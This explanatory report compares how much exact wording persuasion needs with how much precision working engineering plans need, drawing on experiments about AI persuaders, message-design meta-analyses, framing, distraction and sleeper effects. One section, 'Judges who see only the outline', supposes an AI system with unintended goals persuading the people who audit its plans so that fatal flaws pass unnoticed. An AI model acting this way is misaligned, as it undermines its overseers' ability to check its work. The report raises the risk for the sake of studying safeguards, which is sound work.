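# How much precision does persuasion need compared with building things that work

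## What does it mean to ask how much precision persuasion needs?

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. A campaign leaflet, a doctor's advice and a fifteen-minute conversation with a chatbot can all do this. Social scientists have long run experiments to measure how much such messages influence people. Since large language models (the systems behind chatbots) became able to argue fluently, researchers have run similar experiments with the models as persuaders.

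Precision here means how closely a message or plan must match its original form to keep its effect. A message needs little precision if a rough copy persuades nearly as well as the original, and a lot if changing a few words ruins it. Messages rarely stay intact, because people reword them, half listen to them and pass on the bits they remember. Engineering plans also get garbled when someone redraws a diagram, smudges a digit or loses a page. Building is a useful comparison because we have a fairly firm intuition that a machine built from a garbled plan will probably not run, while it is much less obvious whether a garbled argument fails in the same way.

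### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as a form of influence that the target can, at least in theory, resist, unlike coercion and exploitation. It divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents facts, and so degrades the target's decision-making. Deception, or instilling a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

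Some scholars count every kind of influence as persuasion, including threats, while others keep the word for honest argument. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense because a person or AI system instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix honest and manipulative tactics, and an experiment that records the change of opinion measures their combined effect. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with some independence. One agent persuades another by supplying information, arguments or framings that the second agent takes into its reasoning, until it prefers the requested action.

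Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, each of which has trouble with ordinary cases. The first says that manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden. This fits subliminal advertising but not a teenager openly nagging for a new phone. The second treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, which fits Iago's treatment of Othello but again leaves out the nagging. The third defines it as pressure short of coercion, which fits the nagging but not Iago's trickery.

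The distinction is no easier to apply in practice. Jones and Bergen warn that there may be no bright line, and give the example of a message whose facts are all true but selected in a way that misleads. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction contentious, so it covers some persuasion that many people would regard as harmless.

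People also dispute whether to define manipulation by its method or its results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it by method, so an attempt wrongs the target even if it fails. The European Union's AI Act looks mainly to results, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The choice matters for measurement because, in the paper's tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much the model influenced people. Calling a message manipulative also doesn't establish how precisely it must be worded to persuade, since a lie might survive rewording better than an honest argument does.

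### Three kinds of damage

A leaflet might contain the sentence "A bus lane on Mill Road would cut the ride to the station from 25 minutes to 15," and an assembly manual the line "Tighten bolts 1, 4, 2 and 3, in that order, to 25 newton metres." Both can go wrong in three ways.

- **Paraphrase** is a rewording meant to keep the content and change the words. The leaflet might become "With a lane for buses on Mill Road, people would reach the station in 15 minutes, where they now need 25." A careful rewording of the manual leaves the bolts just as tight.
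- **Noise** is random damage to a message, or to the attention of the person receiving it. If a misprint turns the leaflet's 25 into 26, hardly anyone will care. If a misprint turns the manual's 25 into 75, the bolt may snap.
- **Partial reproduction** means passing on some of a message or plan and losing the rest. A neighbour says "apparently the buses would be quicker", and much of the leaflet's point survives. A mechanic who hears only "tighten the bolts" has lost both the order and the force.

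Persuasion can also depend on exact wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures are equivalent. An engineer, by contrast, would design the same part whether the specification gave a 90% chance of lasting ten years or a 10% chance of failing within that time. If manipulation often relies on such effects, it may need more exact wording than honest argument does, but this is an untested guess.

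### Measuring what survives

We have to measure a persuasive effect before we can say how much of it survives. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and then rated the stance again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the average final ratings of the persuasion group and the control group. For AI persuaders, it was 13.9 points across the first two studies.

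A control group accounts for changes in ratings that the persuader didn't cause. People have second thoughts, get bored or misremember their first answer. With random assignment, these changes are the same on average in both groups, so subtracting the control group's average change from the other group's removes them. The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In the Gemini experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants read information cards that favoured one side, so the effect is what the model added beyond one-sided reading. That is a harder test than comparing the model with small talk.

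An average shift of 13.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 14 points, or that one person in seven swung from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed put, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues counted converts separately. Among people who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Percentage points can also refer to different scales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates one experiment in which AI raised people's error rate by 40 points alongside others that moved agreement by 9 or 12, and the numbers alone don't show that the first effect was larger.

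Retention is the effect of the degraded version divided by the effect of the original, with both measured against a control group:

retention = (degraded − control) / (original − control)

Suppose average agreement is 50 in the control group, 62 among people who read the original message and 59 among people who read a paraphrase. The original's effect is 12 points and the paraphrase's is 9, so retention is 9/12, or 75%. Dividing the raw scores, 59 by 62, would give 95%, even though the paraphrase lost a quarter of the effect.

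The same calculation can show how much of a persuasive effect lasts over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a retention of about 14%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5%. Ratios based on such small effects are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.4 runs from −1.1 to 1.9, so even if the original 7.3 were exact, the human persuaders' retention could be anything from below zero to 26%.

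Another condition in those experiments resembles partial reproduction. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its effect dropped by 4.2 points, leaving roughly 70% of the original effect. But the AI wrote new short messages rather than shortening its long ones, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much of its effect a truncated message would keep.

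For something built, we measure performance instead of agreement, and the control is what happens without the device. If a pump moves 100 litres a minute, a copy built from a damaged drawing moves 60, and no water flows without a pump, retention is 60%. We compare persuasion with building because we suspect that partial results like this are uncommon in building, and that a damaged drawing more often produces a pump that either works fully or doesn't work at all.

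### Adding up, or needing every part

A simple model quantifies that suspicion. Suppose a message or a plan has 20 parts, and each part is copied correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. On average, 18 parts will be copied correctly.

An additive effect is the sum of its parts, so losing one part removes only that part's share. If the 20 parts carry equal weight and each has a 90% chance of surviving, a copy keeps 90% of the effect on average, and most copies fall within about 7 percentage points of that. A conjunctive effect needs every part, so losing one can eliminate the whole effect. The chance that all 20 parts survive is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. The other 88% of copies have no effect, although most of them lack three parts or fewer.

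| Parts | Chance that each part survives | Additive effect: average share kept | Conjunctive effect: chance that it survives intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 90% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 37% |
| 20, after three successive copies | 0.9 per copy | 73% | 0.2% |

In this model, an additive message keeps the same average share of its effect however many parts it has, but a conjunctive plan becomes much less likely to work as parts are added. For a 20-part conjunctive plan to work nine times in ten, copying can spoil only about one part in 190. An additive message keeps nine-tenths of its effect on average even when copying spoils one part in ten.

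The comparison depends on each part being damaged independently. If the 20 parts survive or fail together, the conjunctive plan also survives 90% of the time. Repair can also reduce the effect of damage. A builder who notices that a drawing omits a valve can add one, and a reader can often guess a missing word.

The hypothesis is that persuasion is nearer the additive end and building is nearer the conjunctive end. The first half has some early support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI persuaders that used different strategies in three experiments with 76,977 participants. It measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Taken at face value, this means that removing one claim from a conversation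 of 25 would reduce persuasion by about a third of a point.

That reading may be too literal, since the pattern is a correlation across strategies that also differ in other ways. A similar link appeared in the 2026 experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations for it. The first, the additive model, is that each claim adds a little. The second is that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing, so losing any of the others would make no difference. The third is that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, so a garbled claim might count for as much as a sound one. Under any of the three, a message could still persuade after some of its claims were lost or garbled. Participants in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reported that a plausible overall narrative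 persuaded them even when they distrusted specific details.

Real cases mix the two types. A five-step argument can fail at any step, at least with a listener who is following closely. A house without a door handle is still a house, and engineers add backup parts so that one failure will not bring down the whole. In a mixed version of the model, 4 of the 20 parts are essential and the other 16 each add an equal share. The average retention is then 0.9⁴ × 0.9, or about 59%, well below the additive figure and well above the conjunctive one.

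Very strong persuasion might also work differently from ordinary persuasion. In computer science, an adversarial example is an input found by searching for a small, specific pattern that makes a perceiver or model go wrong. If some messages do this to people, a small change to one could ruin its effect, just as a small change to a machine drawing can stop the machine from working, and we could learn little about such messages from evidence on everyday arguments.

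### Judges who see only the outline

A coarse evaluator is a person or machine that scores a plan on a summary or a few broad features without checking every detail. Examples include a minister who judges a dam from a two-page brief and an AI model that grades a long proposal from its abstract. The scoring error is the difference between the score and the plan's true worth.

AI systems can write plans faster than anyone can check them line by line, so the people who must approve those plans will often judge them coarsely, for example from an outline. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with objectives its developers never intended could use persuasion on the people who audit it. An outline paraphrases a plan and leaves parts of it out. If persuasion needs less precision than building things that work, an outline drops the details that decide whether the plan works but keeps most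 of what makes it appealing, so a judge could miss a fatal fault and still be persuaded. If strong persuasion depends on exact wording instead, an outline would weaken it, and rewriting an AI's output before anyone reads it would be a simple safeguard.

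## Does the exact wording of a persuasive message matter?

Researchers usually test this by writing two versions of a message, showing each to a random half of the participants and comparing how much each version persuades them. They have run such comparisons for decades, testing, for example, whether to tell a story or give statistics, and whether to mention the other side's arguments. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, gathered 1,149 of these studies, with 280,591 participants in total, and found that the choice of version usually made little difference.

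### Thirty choices, small differences

O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier experiments) that compared two versions of a message and measured people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. They left out any that compared a message with no message, because they wanted to know which version a persuader should send, not whether to send one. They also required at least ten results for each choice between versions, which left 30 choices.

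They converted every result to a correlation, which here measures how strongly people's responses depend on which version they saw. A correlation of zero means the two versions persuade equally well. The 30 average correlations ranged from about zero to 0.29, with a median of 0.10.

O'Keefe and Hoeken illustrate a correlation of 0.10 with a persuasiveness scale built like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The better version of a message would score three points higher than the other. For a yes-or-no request that about half of people accept, the same correlation means that 55% say yes to the better version and 45% to the worse one. If everyone who would accept the worse version would also accept the better one, nine people in ten give the same answer to both. The remaining tenth would still matter to a candidate in a close election, and O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that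 small differences can have large consequences at scale. They also warn that even these figures may be too high, since experiments that find little effect are less likely to be published.

O'Keefe and Hoeken compared versions with each other, not with a control group, so a small difference between versions could still mean low retention. Suppose people who read nothing average 100 on the IQ-like scale and readers of the better version average 115. If the other version is three points weaker, retention is 12/15, or 80%. If the better version only brings people to 104, the same three-point difference reduces retention to 25%. So the weaker persuasion is, the larger the share of its effect that a small difference in wording could remove.

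Political advertising persuades people very little. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The control group watched a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of its target candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

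Professionals made all the advertisements, which differed in their words, pictures, sponsors and targets. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and it made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group had paid. The variation between advertisements was no larger than chance could explain. This counts against the idea that campaigns succeed by finding the right formula, but it is weaker evidence about retention. With an average effect of 0.05 points, it would be hard to detect in these experiments if one advertisement were twice as effective as another.

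### Why the next message may not follow the average

Someone about to send a message cares more about what that message will do than about the average of past studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, which is the range where we should expect the result of a new, similar study to fall 95% of the time. A confidence interval, by contrast, gives the plausible range for the average. A bus company with years of records may know to within a few seconds that its buses run two minutes late on average, but the next bus could still come ten minutes late or three minutes early.

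Stories, for instance, persuade slightly better than other formats, with an average correlation of 0.07 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.11). The prediction interval runs from −0.11 to 0.24, so a new story could easily do worse than a plain version of the same appeal. Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 include both positive and negative values. The median interval runs from −0.16 to 0.37, which means that if effects follow a bell curve, the version that is usually better would do worse about one time in five.

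| Choice | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss appeal | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Intense or mild language | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Rhetorical questions or statements | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| Metaphorical or literal language | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| Strong or weak threat | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More or less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
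| "Disrupt then reframe" or reframe only | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

O'Keefe and Hoeken checked, wherever they had enough studies, whether matching the version to the audience or topic makes the effects large and consistent. Even when they picked the most favourable condition for each choice, the median correlation was only 0.13, and it stayed at 0.13 when they combined two conditions. Nearly all the prediction intervals still included zero. But they had enough data to examine single conditions for only 15 of the 30 choices, and pairs of conditions for only nine, so a more complicated rule may still exist.

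### A different version is not a paraphrase

Most of this evidence doesn't test paraphrase alone. In Utrecht University's *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*, Hoeken describes the 30 choices as those that remain when the content is "more or less fixed", but several of them change the content. A message with more evidence contains claims that the shorter one lacks, and rewording a weak argument would not make it a strong one.

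The changes closest to rewording have some of the smallest effects on persuasion. Intense language, rhetorical questions and metaphors mostly change how a message makes its points, and their average correlations with persuasion are between 0.02 and 0.07. Stronger arguments and more evidence change the points themselves, and their average correlations are 0.19 and 0.23. The result for evidence fits the link between claim density and persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' AI experiments. This division between wording and content is rough, though, because some changes affect both. Vivid messages, for example, have an average correlation of 0.15 when compared with pallid ones, and vividness comes partly from style and partly from added concrete detail.

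"Disrupt then reframe" is an exception, because it depends on exact wording and has the largest and steadiest effect of all. In the best-known version, a seller says that a packet of cards costs "300 pennies", then adds that this is three dollars and a bargain. The odd phrase seems to confuse listeners briefly, which makes them more likely to accept the sales line. In the original experiments, the trick needed both parts in the right order, so it is conjunctive on a small scale. Changing "300 pennies" to "$3" would keep the meaning but remove the disruption. However, the evidence comes from only 14 results and 1,106 people, mostly on minor requests, so it is of little use for predicting what would change someone's mind on immigration.

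The wide prediction intervals also leave open the possibility that wording matters. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that experimenters typically use a single message to represent a whole category, for example by comparing one frightening leaflet with one mild one. A study's result then reflects both the category and everything particular to those two leaflets. If results vary widely from study to study, the particulars may matter more than the category, even if no one can say in advance which particulars will matter.

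In later work, the same two researchers connected this variability with what they call reconstructability. A variation is highly reconstructable if someone who has one version of a message, and knows how the other should differ, could write the other version. Adding "but you are free to refuse" is highly reconstructable. Making a leaflet more frightening is not, because one writer might add a photograph of a diseased lung and another a statistic about early death. Highly reconstructable variations tend to have more consistent effects. In the 2021 figures, the prediction interval for strong versus weak threats is about three times as wide as the one for rhetorical questions versus statements.

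Some of the apparent unpredictability therefore arises because experimenters who thought they were testing the same thing wrote very different messages. Those messages differed in facts and images as well as phrasing, so the wide prediction intervals don't show that a faithful paraphrase would be risky. The difficulty of recreating a message from its description can't be the whole explanation, though. Anyone can speed up a recording, but the prediction interval for faster versus slower speech still runs from −0.39 to 0.50.

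Differences in method probably account for some of the rest. Coppock and colleagues used the same survey, sampling method and analysis for all their experiments, and the variation nearly vanished. They suspect some of the variability in the wider literature comes from comparing studies with different designs. They tested presidential ads in a year when almost everyone already had a view of the candidates, so we can't assume the same would hold for a leaflet about sunscreen. But their result makes it harder to treat wide prediction intervals as a direct measure of how much wording matters.

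### Cases where a few words changed the answer

Small changes to a survey question can produce large changes in the answers. Since the 1980s the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked different random groups about government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s about a quarter of respondents said the country spent too little on welfare, while more than 60% said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. That difference is equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.4, about four times the median in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review.

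However, the two phrases don't mean the same thing. "Welfare" names a set of programmes, which many Americans associated with waste and with people who could work but didn't. "Assistance to the poor" could include meals, housing or medical care. People who heard the two questions may have been giving sensible answers about different policies. The survey also didn't try to persuade anyone. It shows that a persuader should choose a label carefully, but these two labels are poor paraphrases of each other.

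Forbidding something has the same practical result as not allowing it, but "forbid" sounds harsher. In a survey reported in 1941, pollsters asked some Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy and others whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54% wanted to forbid the speeches, but 75% did not want to allow them. That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between the question's wording and the answer.

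The most famous example of framing, or describing the same outcomes in different words, comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1981 they asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

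This is a correlation of about 0.5. A large replication in 2014, across dozens of laboratories, found an effect about half as big, which is still much larger than the usual effect of a message design choice. The result is among the best evidence that wording can matter when the outcomes are identical, but some psychologists doubt that readers took the two descriptions to mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. The framing effect shrank or disappeared in several experiments that told readers both that 200 would live and that 400 would die.

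Gain and loss appeals come near the bottom of O'Keefe and Hoeken's table, with an average correlation of 0.02 across 165 results. A gain appeal might say that sunscreen keeps your skin healthy, and a loss appeal that going without it damages your skin. Both recommend sunscreen, but they describe the consequences of different actions. Tversky and Kahneman tested something else. They described the same outcomes in two ways and asked people to choose between a certainty and a gamble. The effect they found doesn't carry over to gain and loss appeals in general.

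Even a real framing effect needs only limited precision. "200 people will live" ought to work about as well as "200 people will be saved", because both describe survivors. A paraphrase would weaken the effect if it described deaths instead or also said how many people would die. A careful editor might well make one of these changes for clarity, but most other rewordings should preserve the effect because it depends on which outcomes the sentence mentions.

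The boldest claim for exact wording comes from a 2011 study of voter turnout. Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that, in two elections, turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among people who had answered survey questions about being "a voter" than among those asked about whether "to vote". The two versions ask about the same behaviour, and hardly anyone would say their content differs. The researchers argued that the noun makes people more likely to see voting as part of who they are.

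In 2016 Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment during primary elections, with a far larger sample, and found a difference of approximately zero. A short, ordinary message encouraging people to vote raised turnout more than either set of questions. Bryan's team replied that the new experiment had used less prominent elections and different timing, and in 2019 Bryan and other colleagues argued that a different analysis of the replication's data did find an effect. Even if they are right, the effect depends on the occasion as well as the noun, so the original result is poor support for the idea that changing one word will reliably influence large numbers of people.

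### Letting an AI do the rewriting

Language models can reword a message many times at almost no cost. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles that GPT-3, an early language model, wrote to argue for the same conclusions. GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals under certain conditions when a person improved the model's instructions or picked out its better articles. A propagandist's conclusion can therefore remain persuasive when the text is completely different, although the model may also have added arguments that the originals lacked.

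Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing strict paraphrase in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They studied "copypasta", posts that campaigners copy and paste across many accounts, from two American disinformation campaigns. One claimed that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen the 2020 election, and the other that elites had used the COVID-19 pandemic for profit and power. The researchers told ChatGPT to keep each post's meaning and length while changing as many words as possible and reordering the parts. By their measures, the reworded posts had 44% more varied vocabulary than the copied ones and were about 7% less similar in meaning.

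The paraphrases were good but not perfect. One original post listed vaccine side effects and ended with "You have been warned!". Its reworded versions kept the list but ended with phrases such as "Be careful!" and "Stay cautious!", which sound more like friendly advice than a threat.

In the experiment, 1,200 Americans saw a feed containing a campaign's identical posts, its reworded posts or unrelated control posts. Neither campaign feed significantly changed average belief in the false claims on any of three measures. Compared with the control group, people who saw reworded posts thought that slightly more of the public agreed with the campaign's broad claim. The rise was smaller among people who saw identical posts and could have been due to chance. Identical posts made people less willing to share a post from the campaign, while reworded posts had no detectable effect on sharing.

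Compared with the control posts, the reworded posts raised belief in the exact false claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, by about 0.3 points on a six-point scale. They also raised perceived agreement more among Republicans and among people who knew less about the topic. Dash and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the result for belief only just reached statistical significance.

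When the researchers compared the two feeds directly, they found few significant differences, so the results don't establish that rewording made the propaganda more powerful. The reworded posts raised perceived agreement by 1.7 points and the identical posts by 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing one by the other gives a retention of 144%, but that figure is meaningless because the original's effect may be zero. The experiment also changed more than the wording. Seven of the ten posts in each feed repeated the campaign's message, and people may react badly to seeing the same words seven times. Showing people a single post once, in its original or reworded form, would avoid that problem.

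A larger test used ordinary people's opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to list their reasons for a political opinion as bullet points and then write a paragraph. In the cases discussed here, one of three AI models also wrote a paragraph from the bullet points, which the person could edit. Both paragraphs therefore started from the same opinion and reasons.

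In the study's fifth experiment, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after reading human or AI-assisted paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further. The researchers had picked pairs of human and AI-assisted paragraphs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions either a lot or very little, based on earlier ratings of qualities such as how clear, confident and knowledgeable each paragraph or its writer seemed. The AI-assisted paragraphs had a 2.87-point advantage where these impressions had changed a lot, but no significant advantage where they had changed little, even though the words were different.

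This suggests that new words persuade about as well as the old ones if readers come away with the same impression of the text and its writer. But the AI changed impressions most when the human's paragraph was weak, so the larger advantage may instead show that it helped poor writers more than good ones. Its paragraphs also weren't strict paraphrases. The AI never saw the human paragraph in these cases, and readers across the main study rated AI-assisted writing 23 points higher for informativeness, which suggests that it often added substance.

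Röttger and colleagues also had the models rewrite some complete paragraphs, which is closer to true paraphrase. Readers' impressions of the writer still shifted by an average of 4.8 points on 100-point scales, about half the shift when the models worked from bullet points. However, the persuasion experiment used only the paragraphs that had started as bullet points.

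## Does persuasion survive noise, forgetting and retelling?

Unlike a good paraphrase, noise, forgetting and retelling can all remove some of a message's content. Experiments have found that persuasion depends much less on learning and remembering a message's arguments than many psychologists had assumed in the 1940s and 1950s. They thought a message persuades people by teaching them its arguments, so anything that stopped people from learning or remembering the arguments would also stop the persuasion.

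### Half-heard arguments

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire split persuasion into reception and acceptance. People must receive a message, which means paying attention to it and understanding it, and then they must accept it. The chance that it changes someone's mind is the product of two probabilities:

chance of persuasion = chance of reception × chance of acceptance once received

Suppose 80% of readers understand a leaflet and 25% of those accept it, so it persuades 20% of readers. If noise halves the number who understand it and changes nothing else, the leaflet persuades 10%, a retention of 50%. So persuasion is partly conjunctive even if the effects of separate arguments are additive, because readers have to understand the leaflet for any of its arguments to persuade them.

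Reception and acceptance can also move in opposite directions. McGuire pointed out that intelligent people understand a complicated message better but are also better at finding its flaws, so people of average intelligence may be the easiest to persuade. Noise could have a similar effect. If it cuts reception from 80% to 40% but leaves people too busy to think of objections, so that acceptance rises from 25% to 60%, the leaflet will persuade 24% of readers instead of 20%.

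In experiments published in 1974, Alice Eagly gave people either an intact message or one that she had garbled by rearranging pieces of its sentences. People took in less of the garbled versions and changed their opinions less. Scrambling sentences is severe damage, though, because it removes the context that lets readers guess a misprinted word. Eagly's results show that persuasion suffers when people can't work out the arguments, but working them out requires much less than getting every word right.

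Chaiken (1980) cites Eagly's work as evidence that an argument is often more persuasive when people understand it, but also cites research in which distraction increased persuasion by making a message harder to criticise. In a 1964 experiment on distraction, Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played fraternity members a speech attacking fraternities. Members who watched an unrelated comic film during the speech tended to agree with it more than those who watched the speaker.

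Distraction can make a message more or less persuasive, depending on how strong its arguments are. In 1976 Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to a message about tuition fees while noting where the letter X flashed on a screen. The more often it flashed, the less the students agreed with strong arguments and the more they agreed with weak ones. The researchers proposed that distraction interrupts people's thoughts about a message, so they lose the chance to think "good point" when an argument is strong or "that doesn't follow" when it is weak.

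This explanation is partly built into the experiment, because researchers in this tradition choose strong and weak arguments by checking which ones prompt favourable thoughts and which prompt unfavourable ones. The explanation also has limits. When psychologists showed people irrelevant slides during a speech, a moderate distraction increased persuasion, but one of the stronger distractions worked less well than the moderate one. This fits McGuire's formula, because a speech can't persuade listeners who hear none of it, even if they raise few objections.

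People who can't or won't follow the arguments often rely on simpler cues. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that when an issue had little personal relevance, the source's expertise influenced people's opinions most. Other experiments found that distracted people relied more on how they happened to be feeling. For these audiences, noise in the arguments may barely reduce persuasion as long as the speaker's title or the mood of the message comes through. Precision matters most when the arguments are good and the audience is paying attention.

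### Opinions that outlast their reasons

In the 1960s Anthony Greenwald asked people to write down their thoughts about a persuasive message. These thoughts predicted their opinions better than the arguments they could remember did. In his cognitive-response account, people largely persuade themselves through their own thoughts about a message, and these thoughts matter more than the text. A reader of the bus leaflet might think "I could get up ten minutes later" and remember that thought long after forgetting that the journey would take 15 minutes. If Greenwald was right, a message only needs to be precise enough to prompt the right reaction, and many different wordings might do that.

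In a study published in 1995, Milton Lodge and colleagues gave people campaign material about two fictional candidates for Congress, recorded which parts they liked and disliked, and contacted them again up to a month later. Most people had forgotten most of the material, but their opinions of the candidates still reflected their original reactions to it. Lodge's explanation was that voters keep a running tally of their reactions. A voter who heard that a candidate opposed a tax they disliked would raise their overall opinion of the candidate slightly, and could then forget why.

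The running tally works only if people form an opinion as the information arrives. Someone who reads about two candidates without comparing them, and is later asked to choose, has to rely on what they remember, so forgetting the arguments changes their opinion.

Even an opinion that outlasts its reasons can fade, as most of the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' AI conversations did over several months. Some effects also seem to depend on memory. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tested messages that warn people in advance about a misleading claim. In one experiment, people read such a warning and then saw a petition wrongly suggesting that scientists disagree about global warming, either straight away or about 10 or 30 days later. The paper reports that reminders designed to refresh people's memory made the protection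 last longer. This is plausible, since a warning about a specific trick is of little use to someone who has forgotten the trick.

### Forgetting the warning before the message

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues compared the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with those of soldiers who hadn't. The film's effect was larger nine weeks after the screening than five days after it. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect. It can arise when a message comes with a reason to doubt it, such as an untrustworthy source. The doubt makes the message less persuasive at first, but later people remember the message without connecting it to the doubt.

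Suppose average agreement is 50 in a control group and 51 among people who read a message followed by a warning that its author was paid to write it. Six weeks later, the control group is still at 50 but the readers are at 54. The effect has grown from 1 point to 4, so retention is 400%. The readers have forgotten the warning, which had been working against persuasion.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) is a meta-analysis of the available experiments. It distinguishes an absolute sleeper effect, in which agreement rises more than in the control group, from a relative one, in which agreement may fall, but more slowly than among people who heard the same message from a trusted source. It excludes cases where a warning first pushes agreement below the control group's level and agreement later returns to that level, because the message has then only stopped backfiring.

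Researchers have disagreed about why the effect happens. Hovland first thought people forget the source, but in follow-up experiments they could still name it when asked. He then proposed that the link between the source and the message weakens, so that thinking about the topic no longer brings the source to mind. Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found that the effect appeared mostly when the warning came after the message. They concluded that the message and the warning influence people in opposite directions, and that the warning's influence fades faster.

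The effect is also hard to produce. In 1973 two reviewers judged it so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it didn't exist. Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion did increase over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had a strong impact at first. Persuasion has little room to rise later if the reason for doubt barely held the message back, or if the arguments are too weak to persuade people once the doubt fades. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message and when the reason for doubt came last.

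Labels on false news stories could have the same problem. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) applies the idea to "disputed" tags and reports that warnings help only briefly. A reader might disbelieve a story because of its tag, then believe it when a friend sends a copy without the tag.

Forgetting can also make a message more persuasive when people forget its weakest part first. Albarracín and colleagues found that a weak argument from a credible source can gain influence over time (University of Illinois, *'Sleeper effect' accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources*). People may remember that an expert supported the conclusion after they have forgotten how poor the expert's reasons were.

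### Playing telephone

Researchers study how messages change in retelling by using transmission chains, a laboratory form of the children's game "telephone". One person reads a story and rewrites it from memory, the next person reads only that version and does the same, and so on. The researchers then count how many of the original details remain at each step. The same method can test how well people pass on working solutions to a practical problem, but most of the research on chains of messages uses stories and news.

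Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, ran 360 chains of three people. Each chain began with a story, such as a report of a disease outbreak in a hospital, that had 9 to 11 pieces of information in five or six sentences. People lost details with each retelling, but they kept more of a story when it included a negative detail or a threat. A disgusting detail made no clear difference.

Acerbi also asked 1,200 other people whether they would share the stories online. Negative details made people more willing to share, but threats did not. People can share a post without remembering or understanding it, and sharing copies every word exactly. So the evidence from chains applies much more to conversation and summaries than to posts that people forward intact.

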